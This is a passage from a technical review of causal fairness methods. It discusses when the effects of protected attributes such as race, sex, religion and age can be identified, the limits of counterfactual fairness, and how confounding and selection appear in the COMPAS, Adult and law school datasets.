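In the last row, the variable that blocks the path is not an ancestor of A. In the credit score example, that variable is family wealth, which does not cause an applicant's race. Regressing the score on race and family wealth still gives a coefficient of exactly 1 on race, which is the true effect, even though the file contains none of the applicant's ancestors. The same holds if the applicant's grandmother was refused a mortgage, provided the refusal matters today only through family wealth. The analyst may therefore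 need to measure only one variable, even when it is hard to decide how many generations to protect. A must not affect that variable. The applicant's own savings would not work, because race may have influenced what they could save, and adjusting for savings would then remove part of the effect.

Plečko and Bareinboim use this last pattern themselves. Their standard fairness model is a template that sorts variables into the protected attribute, confounders that the attribute does not affect, mediators that it does, and an outcome. The template includes a two-headed arrow between the protected attribute and the confounders, like those that link race to age and sex in their COMPAS graph. Any hidden factors that this arrow represents are, by definition, unmeasured ancestors of race. Plečko and Bareinboim still prove that the average effects of race are identifiable under the template, which assumes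 that these factors affect the outcome only through the recorded variables. Their theorem therefore shows that the measurement requirement they attribute to counterfactual fairness is unnecessary for average effects.

### Choosing what to adjust for

Recording an obvious common cause is not always enough. Pearl gives a graph that illustrates this, and it fits a story about religion (A) and income (X). The town where a person grew up, C, affects both. Their grandparents chose the town partly because of their faith and partly because of their wealth, and nobody recorded either. The grandparents' faith also influenced the parents' religion, P, which affects A. Their wealth influenced the parents' wealth, Q, which affects X. One back-door path is

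A ← P ← grandparents' faith → C ← grandparents' wealth → Q → X

The town is a collider on this path. In an expensive town with a large congregation, the grandparents who did not share the local faith were probably rich, since they needed some other reason to settle there. Comparing people from the same town therefore creates an association between religion and inherited wealth. But the analyst still has to adjust for the town, because it directly affects both religion and income. Adjusting for the town together with either the parents' religion or the parents' wealth solves both problems. The grandparents' religion and wealth are both ancestors of A, but neither has to be in the file.

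Recording more ancestors can increase the error if an analyst adjusts for the wrong ones. Suppose the protected attribute is graded, such as the severity of a disability, and A = I + H + U_A, where the three terms are independent and each has variance 1. I directly affects only A, while H is hidden and also affects X with coefficient γ. Without adjustment, the bias in the estimated effect of A on X is γ/3, because Cov(A, H) = 1 and Var(A) = 3. Adjusting for I reduces the variance of A to 2 but leaves its covariance with H unchanged, so the bias rises to γ/2. Pearl's *Linear Models* discusses this problem as bias amplification. Leaving an ancestor that directly affects only A unrecorded causes no bias, and an analyst who suspects other hidden causes should not adjust for it.

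Adjustment also requires overlap. Each value of Z that occurs in the population must include people with each value of A, a condition that Plečko and Bareinboim call positivity. If everyone born in the north had the same religion, the analyst could not compare people of different religions born there. The direct causes of a protected attribute often predict it very well, so overlap can be poor in practice. When 95% of children share their mother's race, only about 50 of 1,000 applicants whose mothers have M = 1 have R = 0, and every comparison within that group depends on those 50. Family wealth would usually leave more overlap, so it may be the better variable to adjust for even when mother's race is also available.

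### Effects without a back-door set

The effect is sometimes identifiable even when no recorded variable blocks the back-door paths. Suppose religion (A) determines which day shopkeepers close (X), and the closing day affects their profits (Y). Region (H), which is unrecorded, affects both religion and profits. Assume that religion affects profits only through the closing day, and that region affects the closing day only through religion. The graph is A → X → Y with A ↔ Y.

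The analyst can calculate the effect in two steps. Nothing confounds religion and closing day, so the effect of A on X is simply the difference between the groups. The only back-door path from closing day to profits is X ← A ← H → Y, and adjusting for religion blocks it. Combining the two steps gives

P(Y(a) = y) = Σ_x P(X = x | A = a) Σ_a′ P(Y = y | A = a′, X = x) P(A = a′)

Pearl calls the condition that permits this the front-door criterion. He illustrates it with smoking, tar in the lungs and cancer, where a hidden gene might cause both the cancer and a craving for nicotine.

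Tian and Pearl found a condition that covers all these cases. The effect of A on all the other variables together is identifiable if and only if no chain of two-headed arrows connects A to one of its children (the variables it affects directly). A chain can have several links, such as A ↔ Z ↔ X, where X is a child of A. The bow graph has a one-link chain, A ↔ X, so the effect is not identifiable. In the shopkeeper graph, the two-headed arrow connects A to Y, which is not a child of A, so the effect is identifiable. An analyst interested in only one outcome can look for such chains among just that outcome and its ancestors. The effect on that outcome is identifiable if there are none, and sometimes even if there are.

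Pearl's 1995 paper opens with an example in which farmers fumigate soil to control eelworms and increase the yield of oats. They choose which plots to treat according to the previous year's eelworm population, which nobody has measured. That population is a direct cause of the treatment, and it also affects the yield through later eelworms and the birds that eat them. Under the graph Pearl assumes, an analyst can still work out the effect of fumigation from the treatment, the yield, and laboratory counts of eelworms before treatment, after it, and at the end of the season. Estimating a causal effect therefore does not always require observing every parent of the treatment, let alone every ancestor.

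This freedom is probably less useful in fairness analysis than in the fumigation example. Fumigation affects few things, whereas race or sex may directly affect schooling, work, health, housing and the outcome itself. Any variable the protected attribute A directly affects is a child of A, and a hidden cause that A shares with any one of its children violates Tian and Pearl's condition. In the law school graph, for example, undergraduate grades, test scores and first-year grades are all children of race. An analyst could seldom defend the assumption that religion affects profits only through closing days, and the comparable assumption about race would be even harder to defend. Most audits will therefore have to rely on the back-door criterion, so the analyst needs recorded variables that stand between A's hidden causes and everything A affects.

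### Whose effect the data identify

So far, "the effect of A" has meant an average over the whole population. A fairness analysis may instead concern one group or one individual, and these effects can differ.

Suppose that in the religion example employers discriminate only in the north, where having A = 1 lowers the probability of a high income from 0.7 to 0.4. In the south the probability is 0.3 for everyone. The recorded rates are again 0.38 for both groups, but the effects are:

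| People considered | Share from the north | Average effect of A = 1 compared with A = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| whole population | 0.5 | −0.15 |
| people with A = 1 | 0.8 | −0.24 |
| people with A = 0 | 0.2 | −0.06 |
| people born in the north | 1 | −0.30 |
| people born in the south | 0 | 0 |

If region is in the data, all five effects are identifiable. They use the same comparisons within regions and differ only in the weights. The population effect weights by P(Z = z), and the effect among people with A = a weights by P(Z = z | A = a). The effect among people with A = 1 is usually the relevant one for a complaint by that group, because it measures how much discrimination has harmed its actual members.

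When A has only two values, the population effect and the effect within each group are identifiable under the same conditions. People with A = 0 already show what their X is under A = 0. If the analyst also knows how often X would equal 1 with A set to 0 for everyone, subtraction gives the rate for the others:

P(X(0) = 1 | A = 1) = [P(X(0) = 1) − P(X = 1, A = 0)] / P(A = 1) = (0.5 − 0.19)/0.5 = 0.62

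The people with A = 1 actually have a rate of 0.38, so the effect on them is −0.24, as in the table.

Counterfactual fairness is harder to identify than a population or group effect. Wu and colleagues order these quantities by what the analyst conditions on: nothing for the population effect, A for the effect in one group, and A together with all the observed features for counterfactual fairness. A affects some of those features, and adjustment does not in general identify an effect conditional on them, even without confounding, because, as Silva explains, the data do not show how one person's outcomes under different values of A are related.

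An auditor can still use the averages to show that a predictor is unfair. If a predictor is counterfactually fair, changing A leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged for every combination of features, so the average is also unchanged in every group. A nonzero effect in any group therefore proves that the predictor treats at least some people unfairly. An effect of zero doesn't prove that the predictor is fair, because gains for some people can cancel out losses for others.

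### Hidden causes that features share

Hidden confounding can also occur among the features, without involving A at all. Suppose A is sex, coded −1 and 1 for two groups of equal size, X₁ is schooling and X₂ is income. Ambition, H, is unrecorded and affects both schooling and income:

X₁ = A + H + U₁

X₂ = X₁ + H + U₂

A, H, U₁ and U₂ are independent, each with variance 1. Raising A by one unit raises income by 1, entirely through schooling. Nothing confounds sex and income, so regressing income on sex gives the correct total effect of 1.

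An analyst who estimates the income equation by regressing income on schooling and sex gets coefficients of 1.5 and −0.5. The schooling coefficient is too high because it partly reflects the effect of ambition, and the negative sex coefficient offsets this with a direct effect that does not exist. The errors cancel in the total effect of sex, 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, but the division into direct and indirect effects is wrong.

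If the analyst's graph has no arrow from sex to income, the errors do not cancel. Regressing income on schooling alone gives a coefficient of 4/3, so the fitted equations imply that one unit of A changes income by 4/3 instead of 1, and every individual's counterfactual change in income is a third too large. The residual X₂ − (4/3)X₁ falls by 1/3 for each unit of A, so a predictor based on it is not counterfactually fair. In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019), Kilbertus and colleagues represent this kind of confounding as correlations between the noise terms in the equations and warn that a predictor built from those terms may not be fair.

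Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) point out in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* that Kilbertus and colleagues consider only hidden causes shared between covariates. The framework of Schröder and colleagues covers hidden causes that the protected attribute shares with the outcome, with mediators, or with recorded confounders. In their example about prison sentences, the hidden variables include the defendant's birthplace, family background and housing situation, any of which could be associated with both race and the sentence.

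Plečko and Bareinboim add one hidden common cause at a time to their template and work out the consequences. In the table, Z stands for the confounders, X the mediators and Y the outcome. The template always includes A ↔ Z.

| Hidden common cause | Average effect of A on Y | Direct and indirect effects |
|---|---|---|
| A ↔ Z | identifiable | identifiable |
| X ↔ Y | identifiable | not identifiable |
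| A ↔ X | not identifiable | not identifiable |
| Z ↔ X or Z ↔ Y | not identifiable | not identifiable |
| A ↔ Y | not identifiable | not identifiable |

Neither arrow in the row for Z ↔ X and Z ↔ Y touches A, but the result follows because Z becomes a collider, as the town was in the story about grandparents. Adjusting for Z opens the path A ↔ Z ↔ Y, while leaving Z out lets the hidden causes that A and Z share affect Y through Z.

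Some of these verdicts can improve when the analyst splits a group of variables into its members and draws the arrows between them, because the more detailed graph may contain a usable back-door or front-door set. Plečko and Bareinboim find no such remedy for A ↔ Y, because the outcome Y is a child of A.

For the X ↔ Y row, they offer two models, with indirect effects of 28 and 4 points. The models are supposed to produce the same data but don't, since the raw gap between the groups is 38 points in the first and 24 in the second. Their conclusion is still correct, as the schooling example shows. If all the variables except sex are normally distributed, a model with no ambition term, a coefficient of 1.5 on schooling and a direct effect of −0.5 produces the same data as the true model, so an analyst could not tell them apart. Recording every ancestor of sex would not help, because ambition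 is not one of them.

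## Why observing every ancestor does not settle individual counterfactuals

Even an analyst who has removed all confounding usually cannot work out how a particular person's features would have differed under a different value of A. Each person has only one value of A, so the analyst never observes the same person's features under two values.

Suppose again that 62% of people with A = 1 and 38% of people with A = 0 have high incomes (X = 1), but now religion and income share no cause. Setting A to 1 for everyone would then give 62% of the population a high income, and setting it to 0 would give 38%. A lender approves exactly the applicants with high incomes. Would an approved applicant with A = 1 have been turned down if A had been 0?

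Let p be the share of the population who would have a high income under both religions. Everyone belongs to one of four types:

| Income with A = 0 | Income with A = 1 | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | p |
| low | high | 0.62 − p |
| high | low | 0.38 − p |
| low | low | p |

No share can be negative, so p lies between 0 and 0.38. Because A is unconfounded, the four types are equally common in both religious groups. Among people with A = 1 and a high income, the share who would have had a low income with A = 0 is therefore

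(0.62 − p)/0.62

This is 39% if p = 0.38 and 100% if p = 0. Every value of p in between produces the same records, so a larger sample would not narrow the range. An experiment that assigned A at random would not narrow it either, because it would only reproduce the two rates.

Among rejected applicants with A = 1, the share who would have been approved with A = 0 is (0.38 − p)/0.38, which can be anything from 0% to 100%. The lender certainly violates counterfactual fairness, because the average effect of A is not zero. But if both approval rates were 50%, we could not tell whether it did.

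Recording more causes of X helps, but recording more causes of A helps only if they also carry information about X. Suppose half of each religious group comes from wealthy families. In wealthy families, 94% of people with A = 1 and 70% of people with A = 0 have high incomes, compared with 30% and 6% in other families. The overall rates are still 62% and 38%. Among the wealthy, at least 64% must have a high income under both religions, because 94% and 70% add up to 164%. Averaging over the two kinds of family puts p between 0.32 and 0.38, which narrows the range from 39% to 100% down to 39% to 48%.

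### Two models with the same data and graph

Plečko and Bareinboim prove a general version of this result in their Proposition 4. Even if no two variables share a hidden cause and the analyst knows the complete causal graph, the data and graph do not identify the difference that counterfactual fairness requires to be zero when A affects the outcome through at least one recorded feature. Their conclusion that this difference is "never computable" from the data and graph is slightly too strong. For instance, if nobody with A = 0 had a high income, p would have to be 0 and the answer would be 100%.

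They illustrate the proposition with the salary example that Silva criticised. The original model gives performance as X = −A + U₁ and salary as Y = A + X + U₂, where A is 1 for men, and U₁ and U₂ are independent standard normal variables. The alternative model changes only the equation for men's performance, from X = −1 + U₁ to X = −1 − U₁. Since U₁ is symmetric around zero, flipping its sign does not change the distribution of men's performance. The two models have the same graph and produce the same data.

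Consider a man with performance 0.5. In the original model his U₁ is 1.5, so as a woman he would have performed at 1.5. The higher performance would exactly offset the loss of the male premium, and his salary would stay the same. In the alternative model his U₁ is −1.5, so as a woman he would have performed at −1.5 and earned 3 units less. So salaries satisfy the counterfactual criterion in the original model but violate it in the alternative.

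The alternative model is far-fetched, because it implies that the best-performing men would have been among the worst-performing women. But the original model is also extreme, because it implies that everyone would keep exactly the same position relative to their group.

Silva fills in the cases between these extremes. Let X(0) and X(1) be the values a person's feature would take under A = 0 and A = 1. Suppose they are jointly normal with correlation ρ and nothing confounds A. The data reveal the mean and variance of each, but not ρ, because nobody has both values on record. Silva considers the predictor

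Ŷ = (X − μ_A)/σ_A

which measures how many standard deviations a person is above the mean of their own group. Its distribution is the same in both groups. For someone with A = 0 and a prediction of z, the prediction with A set to 1 is normally distributed with mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ². A person 1.5 standard deviations above the mean would fare as follows:

| Correlation ρ | Mean counterfactual prediction | Standard deviation |
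|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1.5 | 0 |

The predictor is counterfactually fair only if ρ = 1. Plečko and Bareinboim's two models correspond to the first and last rows. The row for ρ = 0.8 is more plausible, since people who do well in one set of circumstances would often, but not always, do well in another.

A designer avoids the problem by using only recorded variables that A does not affect. The problem arises when the designer extracts information from a feature that A affects, as the residual method in the law school example does.

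### Assumptions that give a single answer

**Monotonicity** means that A never has the opposite effect on anyone, so in the lending example nobody would have a high income only with A = 0. The third type in the table then disappears, p equals 0.38, and the answer is 39%. The assumption rules out, for example, a person with A = 1 who lost a well-paid job because one employer preferred the other religion. Data can refute monotonicity if some recorded subgroup has a lower rate of high incomes with A = 1 than with A = 0, but they cannot confirm it.

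When X is a score with many possible values, monotonicity can help rank applicants, but the size of the difference between them depends on further assumptions. Silva assumes monotonicity to answer Fawkes and his co-authors, who worried that a counterfactually fair predictor would treat an applicant who earned a good score despite a severe disability as average. Monotonicity here means that the disability never raises anyone's score. If a disabled and a non-disabled applicant have the same score, the disabled applicant would have scored at least as high without the disability, and the other applicant no higher with it. A predictor that increases with both potential scores therefore ranks the disabled applicant at least as high as the other.

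**Additive noise** means that X = f(A) + U, where each person's U stays the same whatever the value of A. Changing A then shifts everyone's X by the same amount, which makes ρ equal to 1. This assumption rules out any effect that varies between people, such as discrimination that holds back only the most talented members of a group. It also implies that the distribution of X has the same shape in every group. An analyst can check this, but a match would not prove the assumption. Silva compares X = A + ε with X = A + ε_A, where each person has a different noise term for each value of A. If the noise terms all have the same distribution, no experiment can distinguish the two equations, yet an analyst can reach opposite conclusions about fairness depending on which one they use.

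A weaker assumption is that people keep their rank within their group but not necessarily their distance from the mean. An analyst can always describe a continuous X this way by defining U as a person's percentile in their group. Silva warns that such a U is only a mathematical construct. The formula can fit even if a person at the 80th percentile of one group would not have been at the 80th percentile of the other.

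A fully specified model answers every counterfactual question by ruling out all competing models. Kusner and his co-authors required such a model in 2017. Plečko and Bareinboim object that this demands far more than a graph, and that outsiders would need to know decision-makers' intentions or a company's internal systems. Silva does not dispute that the assumptions are strong, and notes that the 2017 paper called them generally unfalsifiable, even with experimental data, and described such models as provisional conjectures. A counterfactually fair predictor is therefore a reasonable design under stated assumptions, but if an audit reports a single number from such a model, that number depends on the conjecture as well as the data.

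### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness is nearly equivalent to demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. Demographic parity is much simpler and needs no causal model, so if the two were equivalent, the unknown correlation would not matter.

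One half of their argument is that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies parity. They assume that the background variables are independent of A, and note that no causal model they know of has arrows into the protected attributes. Averaging the definition of counterfactual fairness over everyone with A = a gives

P(Ŷ(a) = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | A = a)

The left side is the distribution of predictions that this group actually receives. If the background variables are independent of A, the right side is the distribution that the group with A = a′ actually receives, so parity holds.

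This half is correct under its assumption, which amounts to A sharing no cause with the features. Without that assumption, a predictor can be counterfactually fair and still violate parity, as the predictor equal to the mother's race does.

The converse, that parity implies counterfactual fairness, is more doubtful. Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies parity and declare its output to be the person's background variable, u. Their new predictor returns u. Changing A does not change u, so they conclude the predictor is counterfactually fair.

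Silva objects that calling a number a background variable does not make it one. For example, if a lender approves applicants with high incomes and this gives both religious groups a 50% approval rate, approvals satisfy parity. Rosenblatt and Witter's construction would treat income itself as the background variable, which assumes that religion affects nobody's income. But the same data also fit a model in which changing an applicant's religion would reverse every decision.

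Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that they construct the causal model themselves, and they cite earlier work showing that parity is not enough when the model is given in advance. They prove that the predictor is fair under some causal model. Counterfactual fairness requires it to be fair under the model that describes the world, so "basically" in their title overstates their result.

Their result is still useful when A is unconfounded, may affect every feature, and the graph imposes no other restrictions. In that case, parity is exactly the part of counterfactual fairness that is testable from data. A predictor that violates parity is unfair in every model that fits the data, while one that satisfies parity is fair in at least one of those models and usually unfair in others.

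Rosenblatt and Witter also compare methods on the law school data. One of their simple benchmarks, essentially Silva's predictor, standardises predicted grades within each group and then puts them back on a common scale. It satisfied parity and had a prediction error (RMSE) of 0.919, compared with 0.936 for the method based on inferred knowledge. This is a good result if the goal is parity, but it is evidence of counterfactual fairness only if one already assumes that students would keep their relative positions.

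The same experiments cast doubt on additive noise. If grades and test scores each equaled an effect of race and sex plus independent noise, their residuals would have the same distribution in all groups. Rosenblatt and Witter compared four groups defined by race and sex, and a rank test rejected equal distributions for both undergraduate grades (p = 0.013) and LSAT scores (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁸). With about 20,000 students, even small departures from the model produce tiny p-values. The simple additive model is still wrong for these data, though a more flexible regression might fit better.

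### Parity among people of equal ability

Another way to get a single answer is to change what the counterfactual holds fixed. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) studies a predictor of students' grades. It assumes that each student has an ability K that is independent of A, and that an analyst can recover K exactly from A and the recorded features X. The features also depend on noise, such as a distracting neighbour during homework.

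Pearl's three-step procedure keeps a student's noise the same when it changes A. Generali Lince and colleagues keep only K. They set A to a′ and draw a new X from students with A = a′ and the same ability. Under these assumptions, they prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if and only if

P(Ŷ = y | K = k, A = a) = P(Ŷ = y | K = k, A = a′)

for every prediction y and every level of ability k. This is demographic parity among people of equal ability. Given K, an analyst can check it from ordinary data, because the equation compares groups of real students and never pairs one student's two potential scores.

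The drawback is that the method changes the question. It redraws the noise even when A keeps its actual value, so the comparison no longer includes the student's own prediction. A student who did badly because of a noisy neighbour does not learn what the prediction would have been with the same neighbour and a different gender. The method also treats anything that K leaves out as temporary chance. If K left out a lasting illness that lowered a student's marks, redrawing the noise would average out its effect.

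Generali Lince and colleagues simulate a case where their criterion and ordinary parity conflict. A feature rises with ability in one group and falls with it in the other. Ordinary parity matches high values in one group with high values in the other, so it pairs able students with weak ones. A method that enforced ordinary parity removed the overall gap but left a quarter of the original gap among people of equal ability. Their method removed both gaps, with an 18% larger prediction error.

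On the law school data, the results depended on how they estimated the knowledge variable, K. With K from the 2017 model, the ordinary-parity method left 9% of the original equal-ability gap and their method left 1%, with almost the same accuracy. When they inferred K with a neural network, the ordinary-parity method increased the gap to almost 17 times its original size, while their method reduced it to 20%. Whether ordinary parity is a good substitute for counterfactual fairness therefore depends on an unobserved variable.

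### Calculating the range

An analyst who rejects all these assumptions can report every answer that fits the data and graph. Wu and colleagues do this with response functions. A background variable might have infinitely many values, but when A and X each have two values, it can affect X in only four ways: X is always 0, always 1, the same as A, or the opposite of A. These are the four types in the lending example. The analyst can therefore replace the unknown background variable with the unknown shares of the four types.

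The remaining calculation is a linear programme, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear formula subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the shares, which must be non-negative, add up to 1 and reproduce the recorded distribution. Minimising and maximising the counterfactual difference gives the tightest possible range, because the shares cover every model compatible with the graph. In the lending example, the range is 39% to 100%.

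To allow for hidden confounding, the analyst lets the shares differ between people with A = 1 and people with A = 0. The range for approved applicants with A = 1 then becomes 0% to 100%. Measuring the confounders raises the lower limit to 39% but leaves the upper limit at 100%. Capping the strength of hidden confounding instead cannot narrow the range any further, since even a cap of zero leaves it at 39% to 100%.

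Wu and colleagues found a similar contrast in simulations with four binary variables. When one hidden cause affected all four, every range was 100 points wide. For one group, the range was −45 to 55 points when the true effect along a chosen set of paths was 15. When the variables shared no hidden cause, the ranges for the total counterfactual effect were between 6 and 42 points wide.

To reach a verdict, they choose a tolerance, such as 10 points. A predictor passes if the whole range lies within 10 points of zero, fails if the whole range lies beyond 10 points on one side, and otherwise gets no verdict. They tried this on Adult, a dataset of American census records used to predict income. Of eight groups defined by age, education and marital status, four failed, one passed and three got no verdict. An earlier method, which assumes no hidden common causes, produced wider ranges and left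 four groups without a verdict.

The number of types grows very quickly with the number of causes. A two-valued variable with three two-valued causes can respond in 2⁸ = 256 ways, and one with five such causes in more than 4 billion. Wu and colleagues reduce the total by using types only for the variables that make the effect unidentifiable, but the method is still best suited to small graphs with few categories.

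### Ranges for COMPAS scores

Rho and colleagues replace the linear programme with random sampling in their 2025 study of COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. They repeatedly draw models that fit the data and graph, calculate the fairness measure in each, and report the interval containing the middle 95% of the results. In a test on 50,000 simulated records, the intervals contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects.

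The COMPAS analysis reduces every variable to two values: African-American or not, over 30 or not, male or female, felony or misdemeanour, more than two prior offences or not, and a risk score above 5 or not. It infers the graph with a learning algorithm that allows for hidden common causes, and settles the remaining arrows with background knowledge, for example that criminal history cannot affect age.

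The resulting graph contains no path from race to the score, only hidden common causes, so the counterfactual effect of race is exactly zero. Rho and colleagues conclude that COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race. They put the spurious effect at 23 to 28 points, but if race does not affect the score, the spurious effect is just the raw difference between the groups, which is 25 points. The interval is narrow because the graph already rules out any effect of race on the score.

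Rho and colleagues describe the spurious effect as the rise in the chance of a high score if a defendant of another race had been African-American. This is a mistake, since in their graph that change would have no effect on the score. They argue more convincingly that the gap may still be unfair, because an algorithm could infer something like a defendant's zip code and use it against Black defendants.

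The graph leaves more undetermined for age and sex. The table gives the 95% intervals for the change in a defendant's chance of a high score.

| Defendants | Change | Charge | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 30, more than two priors | to over 30 | misdemeanour | 2.9 to 36.7 |
| under 30, more than two priors | to over 30 | felony | 1.2 to 25.4 |
| women, at most two priors | to male | misdemeanour | 7.9 to 47.4 |
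| women, at most two priors | to male | felony | −6.3 to 31.0 |
| women, more than two priors | to male | misdemeanour | −35.6 to 6.6 |
| women, more than two priors | to male | felony | −40.8 to −2.0 |

The intervals are 24 to 42 points wide, and two of the six include zero. For young defendants with at most two priors, the sampling did not converge, so there is no result. The figures for sex suggest that being male would raise some women's scores and lower others', a difference that is not visible in the overall 6-point gap between men and women.

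The results for age are harder to interpret. Defendants over 30 are 20 points less likely to have a high score, and Rho and colleagues emphasise a negative direct effect of being older, although its interval, −23.5 to 0.1 points, just includes zero. Their interval for the direct effect across all defendants is mostly positive, at −0.4 to 9.8 points, and the two counterfactual effects in the table are also positive. These estimates can all be correct because they concern different people and different paths, but they do not support the general claim that being older lowers the score.

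The intervals also differ from the outer limits of Wu and colleagues because they depend on how often the sampler draws each kind of model. Where several models fit the data equally well, more data would not remove that dependence. Rho and colleagues suggest approximating the outer limits with the smallest and largest sampled values, which would make the ranges in the table even wider.

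## Whether real protected attributes and datasets meet the requirement

An analyst can work out the average effect of a protected attribute A if nothing unrecorded affects both A and the features that A affects, or if recorded variables block every back-door path. Sex at birth comes close to meeting this requirement in most populations, but race does not in any society with a history of racial inequality. Religion, disability and age raise other problems, and the most widely used fairness datasets contain little that would help.

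### Possible causes of each attribute

A child's sex depends almost entirely on chance, so rich and poor families have sons and daughters in nearly equal proportions. Fawkes and colleagues therefore compare the general population to a large randomised trial of birth sex, though they call this an approximation.

It is a worse approximation where parents can choose. Plečko and Bareinboim cite China's one-child policy, which mainly affected urban areas and shifted the sex ratio towards boys. Where a child is born then helps to determine the child's sex, and it also affects schooling and income. The resulting error is probably small. Suppose half of all births are in cities, boys make up 55% of births there and 51% elsewhere, and being born in a city raises the chance of a high income by 40 points. By the bias formula given earlier, an analyst who ignores birthplace misstates the effect of sex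 on income by

0.4 × 0.01/0.249 = 0.016

or 1.6 points. In the earlier religion example, region had the same 40-point effect on income and produced an error of 24 points, because it was much more closely tied to religion than birthplace is to sex here.

Fawkes and colleagues point out that in the United States and many other Western countries, the race a child is born into is correlated with the family's education, socioeconomic status and neighbourhood at the time of birth. These conditions affect almost every later outcome that a dataset might record. Fawkes and colleagues consider the comparison with a randomised trial so far-fetched for race that they leave race out of their formal analysis.

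Residential location shows how hard it is to correct for confounding. Plečko and Bareinboim give the example of redlining, in which a lender rejects applications from certain zip codes and so turns away a disproportionate number of minority applicants. They draw a two-headed arrow between race and location, without claiming that either affects the other. But the right arrow depends on which address the file contains. An applicant's race cannot have affected where their parents lived before the applicant was born, so that address is a candidate for adjustment. Race may well have affected where the applicant lives now, for instance because landlords discriminated against them. Most loan files contain only the current address. Adjusting for it could remove part of the effect of race, but leaving it out could leave some confounding in place.

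Religion raises the same difficulty, and adults can also change it. People usually acquire a religion from their parents along with a place of origin, a language and a share of the family's wealth. Plečko and Bareinboim note that some cities are segregated by religion. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, introduces a wider argument about race with the well-studied case of France. French debate usually contrasts Muslims of North African origin with Christians of European origin, two groups that differ in much more than religion. Adida and colleagues (2010) sent employers applications from fictitious candidates, all of Senegalese origin, and varied only the religion that the application suggested. Employers responded favourably less often to the apparent Muslims. The design removes origin as a confounder because the researchers wrote the applications. An auditor working from a lender's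 records can adjust for origin only if the lender recorded it. Education or marriage may also have led some applicants to adopt or abandon a religion, in which case those features are causes of A.

Fawkes and colleagues suggest that nothing could be said to cause "many disabilities". This is reasonable for some conditions present from birth. Other people become disabled through dangerous work, accidents or untreated illness, which are all more common among the poor, and poverty also damages credit records. As with addresses, timing matters, because a person's occupation before an injury may have caused the disability, while their occupation afterwards may be a result of it. A file with only one column for occupation does not show which of the two was recorded.

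Nothing in a person's life can cause their date of birth, but people of different ages also grew up in different decades, with different schools, laws and job markets. In a survey taken in a single year, age and year of birth determine each other, and no additional column can separate their effects. The analyst therefore has to decide what the counterfactual means. A 60-year-old who had instead been 30 in 1994 would have been born in 1964, and would have had a different education as well as a younger body. If the question is only about the effect of growing older, the decade of birth is a confounder that the analyst cannot adjust for with these data. The decade of birth can also link age to race, since migration and birth rates change the racial make-up of successive generations.

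### Tests on Adult and COMPAS

Plečko and Bareinboim tested whether protected attributes are independent of other demographic variables in two standard datasets. They tested race against age and against sex in COMPAS, and sex against age and against race in Adult. All four tests rejected independence, with p-values below 0.001. Neither dataset includes variables that might explain the associations, and Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that an analysis that allows no hidden common causes is seriously limited.

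A p-value this low means that chance alone would rarely produce so strong an association. The association could still be weak, because Adult has 48,842 records, and in a dataset that large a correlation of about 0.015 is enough for a p-value of 0.001.

*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) gives an idea of how much these associations matter in COMPAS, for an outcome based on reoffending within two years. The rate among white defendants is 2.6 percentage points lower than the estimated rate if every defendant had been white. Differences in age account for about 85% of this gap, and differences in sex account for the rest. The associations therefore have a modest effect. However, the estimate covers only confounding through age and sex, which are in the dataset, and not confounding through childhood poverty or other unrecorded factors.

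Race does not cause a person's sex or date of birth, and neither of those causes race, so Rho and colleagues allow only two-headed arrows among the three attributes in their COMPAS graph. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) also links race to the other two with two-headed arrows, and states that its model does not specify the historical and social processes behind the associations.

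An association between race and age in the COMPAS data could have a hidden common cause, such as migration that brought younger people of a particular race to Broward County. It could also come from selection, because the way people enter a dataset can create associations that do not exist in the wider population. The COMPAS data cover only defendants scored in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 (*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, 2021). If police arrest young Black men at an especially high rate, race and age will be associated among defendants even if they are independent among residents.

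For Adult, comparison with a related dataset suggests selection. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) traces Adult to the March 1994 Current Population Survey, an American household survey. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), the extraction kept only people over 16 who worked at least some hours and had an adjusted gross income above a very low threshold. Two thirds of the people in Adult are men. The larger Census-Income dataset, which comes from the 1994 and 1995 rounds of the same survey, includes children and people without work and is 48% male.

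*A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* fits a Bayesian network, a graph that summarises which variables depend on each other, to both Adult and Census-Income. The Adult network has an arrow from sex to race, which cannot be a causal effect, while the Census-Income network has no link between the two. This difference suggests that Adult's filter created the link, because men and women of different races had different chances of passing it. That seems likelier than some hidden factor influencing both sex and race. The evidence is not conclusive, because the Census-Income network uses a random tenth of the records, about 28,000 people, and could have missed a weak link.

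Such tests are informative about hidden causes and selection only when A cannot affect the other variable. Race cannot affect age, so an association between them points to a hidden cause or selection. An association between race and income could arise without either, because race may affect income. The most worrying hidden causes are those that A shares with income, grades or criminal records, but a simple test of association cannot distinguish this confounding from an effect of A. Independence between race and age also would not show that race and income share no cause.

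### What the standard datasets record

To adjust for hidden causes, an analyst needs information about people's origins and upbringing. The table shows how much of this information common datasets contain.

| Dataset | Usual protected attributes | Parents' race | Place of birth | Family income in childhood | Other family background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | sex, race, age | no | country | no | none |
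| Census-Income | sex, race | no | country | no | parents' countries of birth |
| COMPAS | race, sex | no | no | no | none |
| German Credit | sex, age | no | no, only whether a foreign worker | no | none |
| Law school, variables in the 2017 model | race, sex | no | no | no | none |
| Law school, family background index in the original study | race, sex | no | no | yes | parents' education and occupations |

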